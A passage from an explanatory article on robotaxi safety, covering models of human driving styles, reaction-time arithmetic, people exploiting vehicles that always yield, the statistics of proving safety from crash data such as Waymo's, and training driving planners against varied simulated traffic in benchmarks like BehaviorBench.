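| Gap when following at a steady speed | 9 m | 18 m | 53 m |
| Gap at which braking begins behind a car moving at 10 m/s | 13 m | 26 m | 80 m |

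The conservative driver is already braking 30 metres from the slower car, while the aggressive driver is still accelerating. A robotaxi that predicted moderate driving would be wrong about both drivers.

The extreme settings are convenient for simulation but are not realistic measurements of driving. Treiber and colleagues used a maximum acceleration of 0.73 metres per second squared, which they considered typical of everyday driving, and a headway of 1.6 seconds. The aggressive driver in the table accelerates almost ten times as hard, and its setting for comfortable braking is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

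Real drivers also fall between the three columns. *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* (2022) fills in the range with the formula

λ = λ_tim + ψ(λ_agg − λ_tim)

where λ is any of the parameters, λ_tim and λ_agg are its timid and aggressive values, and ψ runs from 0 to 1. With desired speeds between 15 and 25 metres per second, for example, a ψ of 0.8 gives 23. The values for one driver are correlated, so a simulated driver who follows closely tends to want to go fast too. Developers use drivers like these to fill simulated traffic.

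### Lane changes and social preference

The IDM covers one lane and has no rule for leaving it, so it cannot produce a cut-in. Researchers usually add a second model called MOBIL, as Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, did. Under MOBIL, a driver first checks that the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a set limit. The driver then moves if

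own gain + p × (others' gain) > threshold

Each gain is a change in acceleration, and "others" means the drivers behind in the old and new lanes. The politeness factor *p* is 0 for a driver who ignores them and 1 for a driver who gives their gains the same weight as his own.

Suppose cutting in would let a driver accelerate by 1 metre per second squared more but force the robotaxi behind to brake at 2 metres per second squared, with no effect on anyone else. At a politeness of 0, the total is 1 and the driver cuts in. At 0.3, the moderate setting in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, the total is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, which is above the moderate driver's threshold of 0.1, so the driver still cuts in. At 1, the total is −1 and the driver stays in lane.

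MOBIL's most selfish driver is merely indifferent to the robotaxi, whereas a malicious driver wants it to suffer. A model from social psychology, called Social Value Orientation, can represent both. It assigns each driver an angle φ and assumes that the driver maximises

cos φ × (own benefit) + sin φ × (other's benefit)

At 0 degrees the driver is purely selfish, and at 45 degrees the driver weighs both benefits equally. With the same gain and loss as before, the driver would cut in at any angle from zero up to about 27 degrees. Below zero, the driver values the robotaxi's loss, so might cut in without saving any time. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) reports that software predicted human trajectories with 25 per cent smaller errors when it took account of each driver's orientation.

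Social Value Orientation therefore captures some of a driver's intent, which the IDM does not. But a driver's angle doesn't show whether he is looking at the road, and in this model both selfish and generous drivers know where the robotaxi is. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) places models of attention and risk perception in a separate family. It also finds that the IDM and MOBIL reproduce overall traffic better than they reproduce the differences between drivers or the way a driver adapts.

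### Inferring a driver's style from movement

A robotaxi can try to infer a driver's politeness or aggression, which it cannot measure directly. Sunberg and colleagues simulated a car crossing a four-lane motorway. The software kept many guesses about each nearby driver's hidden parameters, used each guess to predict the driver's next movement, and gave more weight to the guesses whose predictions matched what happened. They compared this method with a planner that assumed everybody drove normally and one that knew every driver's true parameters.

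Knowing the drivers' true parameters helped considerably, and planning with the inferred ones worked almost as well. Inference worked especially well when a driver's parameters were correlated, because the software could then estimate hidden traits, such as politeness, from visible habits, such as following distance. The simulation ruled out crashes by design, so the improvement was in time taken and hard braking. The simulated drivers also followed exactly the kind of model that the software was trying to fit, an advantage a robotaxi doesn't have with real people.

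*Classifying Driver Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, by Cheung, Bera and colleagues, relies on human judgement instead. They showed 100 people animations of real cars on a Californian motorway and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how aggressive, reckless, threatening, careful, cautious and timid each driver seemed. They then fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from the car's movement, including its speed relative to neighbouring cars, its distance to the car in front and its drift within the lane. The formula's average error was less than one point.

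The formula predicts how a driver looks to other people, which may not match the driver's actual state. For example, drifting within the lane raised the aggression score, but a driver who is drunk or reading a message may also drift. A robotaxi that mistook such a driver for an aggressive one would expect him to be watching for gaps when he might not be watching the road at all. Malicious drivers are also hard to identify because they can drive normally until they act.

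### Drivers who react late

Reaction time matters more than its size suggests. Suppose a driver travelling at 15 metres per second comes upon a vehicle stopped 40 metres ahead and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers some distance before the driver reacts and more while braking. With a reaction time of one second, the total is

15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 31 metres

and the car stops about 9 metres short. Treiber and colleagues give one second as a typical order of magnitude for reaction delays. If the driver was looking at a phone for the first second and a half, the reaction takes 2.5 seconds. The car has then covered 37.5 metres before the brakes come on, leaving only 2.5 metres, and it hits the stopped vehicle at

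√(15² − 2 × 7 × 2.5) ≈ 13.8 metres per second

or about 50 km/h. The driver has lost almost none of the original speed. The limit for avoiding the collision is a reaction time of about 1.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 2 seconds hits at 9 metres per second.

If the stopped vehicle is a robotaxi at a red light, an attentive driver behind it looks the same as a distracted one for the first second, because neither has begun to brake. By 1.6 seconds, it is too late for the driver to stop. The robotaxi therefore has about 0.6 seconds in which the lack of braking is a warning and the driver could still prevent the crash. It might use that time to sound its horn or, if it has room, move forward. Stopping early and gradually where it can, and leaving space in front, helps more.

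The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has no reaction delay, so its simulated drivers brake the instant the gap becomes too small. Treiber and colleagues list accident-free behaviour among the model's advantages, and it is useful for studying traffic jams. But it removes one of the main dangers from robotaxi tests, because no IDM driver will run into the back of the robotaxi.

Averaging the possible outcomes is misleading, as it is for a car that might turn or go straight, because the average is a driver who brakes slightly late. The planner has to prepare for a driver who never brakes, without assuming that every approaching car will fail to stop. Alcohol makes this harder because it can impair steering as well as delay braking, so a drunk driver may also leave the lane.

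### Drivers who yield when they need not

Hesitant drivers are also hard to predict, though they seem less dangerous. At a junction where a hesitant driver has right of way, the robotaxi correctly waits, but the driver waits too. After a few seconds, the robotaxi may reasonably infer that the driver is giving way and start forward, just as the driver also decides to go. Both then stop, now partly in the junction, and it is still unclear which will go first.

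In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested five planners among simulated drivers of different styles, in 1,000 situations chosen for heavy interaction. All five scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. The best planner scored 64 out of 100 among aggressive drivers and 48 among cautious ones. A largely rule-based planner, which could not change lanes, scored 34 and 17 respectively.

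A planner scored zero in a situation if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination, so planners may have lost some points by getting stuck rather than crashing. Cautious drivers block a junction for longer than aggressive ones. The delay is more a nuisance than a danger until drivers behind lose patience and start to overtake. The result depends on how the researchers defined caution, but it is a useful warning to developers who test only against aggressive drivers.

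### Exploiting a car that always yields

An aggressive driver takes any available gap, while a malicious driver looks for the situations the vehicle handles worst. Between them are many ordinary people who would take advantage of a robotaxi if they knew it would give way.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses encounters between pedestrians and drivers at crossings as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the driver each want the other to wait. Pedestrians now usually wait even when they have right of way, because a collision would hurt them more and the driver may be drunk or not looking. If driverless cars reliably stop, pedestrians can cross when they like, and may gain by stepping out unpredictably to force a car to slow.

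The same reasoning applies to a driver deciding whether to cut in. Suppose the manoeuvre saves time worth 1 unit and a collision would mean a loss of 10,000 units. Cutting in is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other car fails to yield is below about 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 times, the expected loss is 10 units and the driver stays in lane. With robotaxis that fail only once in 100,000 times, the expected loss falls to 0.1 units, so the driver exploits their better braking and cuts in.

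Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, also expected driverless cars to cut in on each other, because each could rely on the next to brake. Winning at chicken requires a willingness to crash, which no responsible developer would build into a car. He thought the remedy was to change streets and the law, either with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking or by giving pedestrians more of the city centre.

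The effect is probably weaker for now. Millard-Ball described a city full of driverless cars, whereas today a person has to pick out the robotaxi from among cars whose human drivers may not stop. His pedestrian is also safe only if the car has room to brake, and at 15 metres per second that takes 16 metres, which no software can shorten. Even if the robotaxi yields, someone who cuts in risks a fine, other drivers' anger and being recorded by the robotaxi's cameras.

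Experimental evidence partly supports this idea. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* describes a driving-simulator study in which participants were told that the automated vehicles were programmed to drive defensively. Participants' brain activity differed between encounters with automated vehicles and with human drivers, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they valued their options differently. Their behaviour differed only in part. The participants risked no injury or fine, and they knew about the cars' caution from the researchers, not from experience. The result therefore supports the proposed motive more than any estimate of how often people would act on it on real streets.

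People who harass a stationary robotaxi by standing in front of it or boxing it in with a car may want amusement or a protest, and gain nothing from getting anywhere sooner. The danger is small because the vehicle isn't moving. A human driver might shout, get out or edge forward, and that risk discourages most people. An empty car just stays stopped, so they can block it for as long as they like. Better trajectory prediction helps little, since the robotaxi can already predict that the obstacle won't move.

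### Why past frequencies mislead

A developer could respond by measuring how often people cut in front of its vehicles. Suppose they do so in 3 per cent of 10,000 encounters, with a statistical uncertainty of only about a third of a percentage point either way. That estimate comes from people who had not yet learned how the robotaxi behaves. If they discover that it always gives way, the rate may climb to 10 per cent, and nothing in the original data would indicate the increase. Scientific American predicted that pedestrians would adapt in this way as they learned how the cars behaved, and that traffic flow might become chaotic.

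The developer's software updates also change how often other drivers cut in. An update that leaves larger gaps gives them more room to do so, and one that makes the vehicle more assertive may deter them. Data recorded with the old version can therefore be inaccurate for the new one, even in the same city.

How often a failure occurs in ordinary traffic doesn't predict how often a malicious driver can cause it. If a robotaxi mishandles one situation in 10,000, drivers who act without regard to that weakness will trigger it about once in 10,000 encounters. Someone who knows about it can trigger it every time, and the same trick should work on the rest of the fleet because the vehicles share software. Developers therefore have to consider the worst action a malicious driver could take and how hard it would be to discover.

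An autonomous vehicle can't plan for the worst action by everyone, because any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, and a robotaxi that treated this as likely could not drive on roads with oncoming traffic. How much bad driving a vehicle must be ready for is partly a legal question. Its planner can base normal progress on likely actions while keeping an escape route, such as space to brake, in case of unlikely ones.

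### When the robotaxi surprises the driver behind

Autonomous vehicles can also surprise human drivers, who expect the car in front to drive as a person would. A robotaxi violates that expectation when it stops for a harmless plastic bag or passes up a gap that a human would have taken.

The risk of a rear-end collision when a robotaxi brakes suddenly depends on the gap behind it. If both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake equally hard, the follower needs 15 metres of gap for every second of reaction time. The moderate driver in the table above, 18 metres back, has about 1.2 seconds to react to an emergency stop. The aggressive driver, 9 metres back, has 0.6 seconds. With a normal reaction time of one second and both cars braking at 7 metres per second squared, the aggressive driver hits the robotaxi at a closing speed of 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h, even when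 paying full attention.

If the robotaxi brakes more gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, which was enough for the cut-in even after a one-second delay, the same follower can react after a second, brake at 7 metres per second squared and lose only about 2 metres of the gap. A planner that detects a cut-in early therefore protects the people behind as well as those in front. A false alarm that triggers full braking puts the people behind at risk.

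Excessive caution can also cause unnecessarily hard braking. The conservative driver's 53-metre gap is long enough for another car to move in comfortably. If a car moves in 30 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower, the conservative driver brakes at 5.7 metres per second squared under the IDM, although less than half a metre per second squared would avoid a collision. A robotaxi with similar settings would encourage other cars to cut in and then brake hard for each of them.

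In 2019 MIT News attributed the conservative driving of self-driving cars partly to software that assumed all humans behave alike. Sunberg and colleagues cited a study of early vehicles that had driven more than 1.2 million miles without being legally responsible for an accident, but had been in more accidents per mile than the average American car because other drivers kept hitting them. Those vehicles are several generations old, so their accident rate does not apply to current robotaxis, but a vehicle can evidently obey the law and still be in more crashes than average.

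## Why road mileage alone cannot establish safety

A developer could try to measure a vehicle's safety by driving it, counting its crashes and comparing the number per mile with the human average. This works fairly quickly for minor crashes, but fatal crashes are so rare, even among poor drivers, that measuring their rate takes an enormous distance.

### What a run without a death proves

Suppose a vehicle has fatal crashes at an unknown but constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without one is

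e^(−λn)

If λ were high, a long run without a death would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 per cent chance, which gives

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

After *n* miles without a fatal crash, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fatal crash rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. This limit is weak unless *n* is very large. A vehicle with no deaths in 3 million miles could still have a true rate of one per million miles, about 90 times the human rate.

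The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The report uses the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its vehicles were no worse than that, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

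### Proving a modest improvement

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if nobody dies. A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and the developer then has to determine whether a difference between the fleet's fatality rate and that of human drivers is real or due to chance.

If a fleet should have *x* crashes on average, the actual number typically varies by about √x either way. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ the vehicle's lower one. Over *n* miles the expected difference is (λ₀ − λ)n crashes, and the chance variation in the vehicle's own count is about √(λn). For a convincing result, the difference has to be about two and a half times the variation, which gives

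n = λ × (2.49 / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 2.49 is the sum of two standard values. The first (1.645) allows at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting an improvement that doesn't exist. The second (0.842) gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement.

For a vehicle with 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 11 billion miles. For one with 5 per cent fewer it gives 215 billion, because the difference between the rates is squared. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for more frequent events:

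| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

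These figures are optimistic in that they treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. However, a developer whose vehicles are much safer than human drivers needs far fewer miles to show it.

### Why most miles teach and test little

Most driving is uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues estimate in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that the average American driver's chance of a crash is about 1.9 in a million per mile, or one crash every 530,000 miles.

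Their experiments show how much this slows both learning and testing. In one, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest a simulated self-driving car and earned a reward whenever the car crashed. The network made no progress when it trained on all the data, because 99.3 per cent of the moments came from situations with no real danger of a crash, and these masked the rest. Once the researchers discarded those moments, the network learned to cause crashes.

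In another experiment, the car repeatedly drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway in ordinary simulated traffic. It crashed about once in 6 million drives. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives, or 76 million kilometres, so developers also use simulated traffic designed to expose failures.

Dangerous events are rarer still when several conditions must occur together. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the difficulty to both the scarcity of dangerous events and the huge number of variables that describe a traffic situation. Suppose a robotaxi meets an aggressive cut-in every 1,000 miles. The road is wet in 1 of 20 of these cut-ins, a motorcycle is hidden behind the other car in 1 of 500, and an emergency vehicle is approaching in 1 of 100. If these conditions are independent, all four coincide on average once in a billion miles. A fleet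 that has driven 271 million miles has a 76 per cent chance of never having met that combination, and even if it has, a single encounter is too few to learn from or to estimate a failure rate.

There may be thousands of such combinations. If there are 1,000, each occurring once in a billion miles, the fleet meets one every million miles on average. It is usually a different one each time, so past miles provide little information about the next.

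The situations that are rare for human drivers may also be a poor guide to the ones that self-driving software handles badly. Henry Liu, who worked with Feng on the experiments, estimates that about 95 per cent of self-driving vehicles' accidents and handovers to a human happen in situations that people find routine. His estimate appears in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, a Bloomberg CityLab article (Zipper, 2026).

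### The largest record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. More than a third of those miles came in the previous six months. Waymo publishes its crash counts with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes.

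| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The interval in the first row is based on the long-run averages compatible with a count of 3 crashes. A fleet averaging 8.8 crashes over this distance would have 3 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one averaging 0.6 would have 3 or more just as rarely. Dividing these limits by 58 gives 1 to 15 per cent of the human number. The calculation treats the human estimate as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

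Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The estimate has also changed little as mileage has grown. Waymo (2026) reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, and the figure was 94 per cent at 220 million.

The benefit varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the estimate for human drivers, but rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below it. This is probably because a robotaxi can do little about a distracted driver behind it.

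### The human benchmark

Everything in that table depends on the column of expected human crashes. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its robotaxis used, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ widely within a city. It cannot yet adjust for time of day.

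Unreported crashes also complicate comparisons with human drivers. Until June 2025 robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, and they still have to report every alleged injury, whereas people often avoid reporting crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which if anything favours the human drivers.

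Until the summer of 2026, the main safety comparisons came from Waymo or its partners. Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The journalist Timothy Lee replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that he could think of nothing obvious the company was withholding from its crash statistics. He agreed, however, that outsiders should do more of the analysis.

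Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 crash reports from all operators for *Rise of the machines*, a later outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and only 22 per cent met or might have met that test. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes, in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, which is 68 per cent lower (interval 60 to 75). Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

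The researchers' judgements about reporting were subjective, but the study reached a similar conclusion to Waymo's using different rules. It could not check other companies this way. They do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026).

### Disputes over the comparison

Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the human figures only partly addresses this objection. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. They could not correct for the difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

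Robotaxis are also often empty. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving car safety, pointed out to Zipper that about half of Waymo's California mileage has no passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect using the more severe crashes of all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024. Somebody was hurt in 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when someone was inside the vehicle, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

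That is a large correction, but it applies to the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo's best reply is that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineering mailing list, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their vehicles look safer. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive. But if such drivers had half the average rate of serious-injury crashes, they would still have had 29 over the distance Waymo drove, compared with Waymo's 3. Limiting the comparison to newer cars also makes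 little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

Waymo vehicles have been in too few fatal crashes to show whether their rate is above or below the American average. Zipper reported two in about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared this with the American average of one death per 80 million miles and concluded that Waymo's rate was higher. But two crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the American average of 1.25.

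The comparison also mixes deaths with vehicles involved in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but two vehicles were in a fatal crash, and a fleet has to count the crash if either vehicle was its own. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes instead of 2. Whether Waymo appears safer or less safe than human drivers therefore depends on the method, and neither result is evidence of a real difference. Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles.

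### New software, new places and unreleased vehicles

Waymo's record is strong evidence about average crash rates on the streets where it has driven, with the software it used and the remote staff who advised its cars. Applying that evidence to anything else requires an argument that the new case is similar enough.

Software updates are the most frequent change. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major ones. Waymo instead pools all its versions, because dividing the miles would leave too few for statistics. Both positions are reasonable, and the 3/n bound shows why they conflict. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If a new version ran on the whole fleet for a week without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.75 per million miles, more than three times the human rate of 0.21. Three and a half weeks without such a crash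 would show that it was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was as good as Waymo's own average would take another 271 million miles without one, or more than a year of driving. By then, the company would probably have changed the software again.

New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it has had none in either. In Los Angeles, with 67 million miles, the 3/n limit is 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so this figure alone does not rule out that Waymo is worse than human drivers there. More frequent types of crash can show a difference sooner: at 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo already had 94 per cent fewer airbag crashes than the human estimate (Waymo, 2026), too large a difference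 to be luck. Similar results in several cities are a reason to expect good ones in the next, but the developer still has to check whether people drive differently there.

Expanding to new types of road can be a bigger step. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after incidents that included three robotaxis entering a closed construction zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo said its construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate would not have included them. Its published record also covers only surface streets.

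A vehicle that has not been released has no driverless miles. Its developer can collect test miles with an operator at the wheel, but the operator prevents many of the crashes that would reveal the failure rate. Engineers then have to work out what the software would have done if the operator had not intervened, so even this road evidence depends partly on simulation.

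## Training a driving system against varied drivers

Simulated crashes harm no one, and developers can make dangerous encounters as frequent as they like. They usually train planners in simulation by reinforcement learning. A network drives, receives rewards for progress and penalties for crashes, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. What it learns depends heavily on the traffic agents, which are the simulated road users around it. For example, a robotaxi learns to push in if every traffic agent brakes for it.

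### Five ways to supply the other drivers

| Traffic agent | What controls it | Response to the robotaxi | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of a real driver | None | Can drive straight into the robotaxi |
| Rule-based | A formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Brakes to keep its gap | Predictable and uniform |
| Imitation | A network that copies recorded driving | Learned from recordings | Few dangerous examples to copy |
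| Self-play | A copy of the network in training | Learned, and improves during training | May adopt habits that people don't share |
| Style-conditioned | A network that takes a driving style as input | Depends on the style | Styles reflect the designer's choices |

Replayed drivers repeat what real people did, but they do not react to the vehicle in training. If the robotaxi in the cut-in brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the replayed driver behind keeps the recorded speed and hits the robotaxi. Replay can therefore teach a planner how people move but not how they respond to it, and may penalise sensible braking.

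Rule-based agents respond to the planner, but always in the same way. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that a planner trained among them can learn to exploit this predictability. Drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), for instance, have no reaction delay, so a planner could learn that forcing its way in front of people is safe.

Imitation models produce the most lifelike traffic. SMART, which won a 2024 competition for simulating road users, predicts the next half-second of movement for everyone in the scene, then predicts again from the result. Its errors can still build up, as in any network trained by imitation.

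Self-play needs no recordings of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) describes it as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more skilful as the network does. Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, but in those games a player only has to win. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that drivers also have to coordinate. A network rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive on the wrong side of the road if all its copies did the same.

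A milder version of this happened when Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one joining from a side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the give-way lines from the cars changed the outcome only once. The copies driving the cars had their own working arrangement, which would be dangerous if a human on the main road expected to go first.

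Style-conditioned agents can take their styles from people or from numbers that a designer sets. Srewa and colleagues took styles from their recordings of 15 people, which total about two hours of driving. At each step, their agent looks up the two most similar moments in the recordings of the chosen style and uses them as examples. They tested each agent only as the car under test, so it is not yet clear how much a planner would gain from training among such agents.

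### BehaviorBench: self-play among unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test whether skill learned in self-play carries over to other traffic. They considered existing tests too easy. On Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 mostly routine scenarios, a rule-based planner called PDM scores 92 out of 100 by following its lane and checking for collisions. On BehaviorBench, all five planners did worse among cautious drivers.

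For a harder test, they ranked situations in Waymo's public recordings by how much interaction each involved. The score depended on how many other road users' paths crossed the car's, how sharply the car braked and steered near them, how long it was within three seconds of a collision, how many road users were nearby, and the distance to the destination. They halved the score of any situation that needed no turn or lane change. The top 1,000 situations became the interactive set, and another 1,000, drawn at random, represent ordinary driving.

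In each scenario the planner controls one car and a traffic model controls the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements. The score is

score = C × R × D × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

*C* is 1 if the planner causes no collision, *R* is 1 if it stays on the road, and *D* is 1 if it reaches its destination; otherwise, each is 0. The terms in brackets range from 0 to 1 and measure smoothness, how well the car's direction matches the lane's, and how close it keeps to the centre. A planner is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it, but not if another vehicle hits it while it is standing still.

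The table gives average scores out of 100 on the interactive set, with the traffic model at the head of each column.

| Planner | IDM | Self-play | SMART | Replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| PDM (rule-based) | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| SMART (imitation) | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
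| Hybrid of PDM and self-play | 48.5 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

The self-play planner scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among rule-based (IDM) drivers and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. On successful trips it lost about 40 points whatever the traffic, roughly 15 for abrupt driving and the rest for straying from the lane's direction and centre, so nearly all of the difference between the scores comes from failed trips. It reached its destination in 97 per cent of scenarios among its copies, 80 per cent among IDM drivers and 64 per cent among replayed human drivers.

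It caused a collision in 0.5, 4.0 and 21.2 per cent of scenarios respectively. The last figure probably overstates the danger, because a replayed driver can't brake for a car that pulls out, whereas most people would. But PDM caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of the same replayed scenarios. It avoided many risky encounters by staying in its lane, and it reached its destination in 21 per cent of the replayed scenarios.

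More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play planners for 10¹¹ steps of a tenth of a second, or about 300 years of driving, and tested them at intervals. The planners' collision rate with copies of themselves stayed near zero, while their rate with IDM drivers was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. Adding comfort and lane-keeping to the reward widened the gap between the two rates.

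*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), by contrast, reports that performance improved in proportion to the amount of training. The two findings are compatible, because a planner can improve overall and still depend on other drivers behaving like copies of itself.

### Why cautious drivers caused more trouble

The self-play planner caused collisions in 5.9 per cent of scenarios among cautious drivers but only 0.9 per cent among aggressive ones. In 1,000 scenarios, that is 59 collisions against 9, a difference too large to be due to chance. SMART showed the same pattern with a larger difference, 15.3 per cent against 1.7 per cent.

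A likely explanation is that the self-play planner is itself assertive, so aggressive drivers resemble the copies it trained with. It scores 58.4 among aggressive drivers, almost the same as among the copies. A cautious driver may slow down or stop in a space the planner expects to be clear when it arrives.

Distelzweig and colleagues made the "cautious" drivers by rewarding them for arriving at under 5 metres per second and for driving smoothly, but also for keeping half a metre to one side of the lane's centre. That position alone could cause some sideways contact. Even so, a developer that varies its traffic only from normal to aggressive would leave out the drivers this planner handled worst.

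The simulated drivers are also only moderately realistic. Distelzweig and colleagues compared their speeds, accelerations, distances and collisions with those in the recordings. Recorded humans scored 0.80 for realism and random movement scored 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, IDM 0.67 and the self-play drivers 0.64. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers were about as realistic as IDM, scoring between 0.65 and 0.68. On speed and acceleration alone, these drivers scored at most 0.27, compared with 0.50 for recorded humans.

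BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs. Its results are good evidence that a planner can fail among drivers unlike those it trained with, but the 5.9 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the planner would hit hesitant drivers on a real road.

### Giving every driver different priorities

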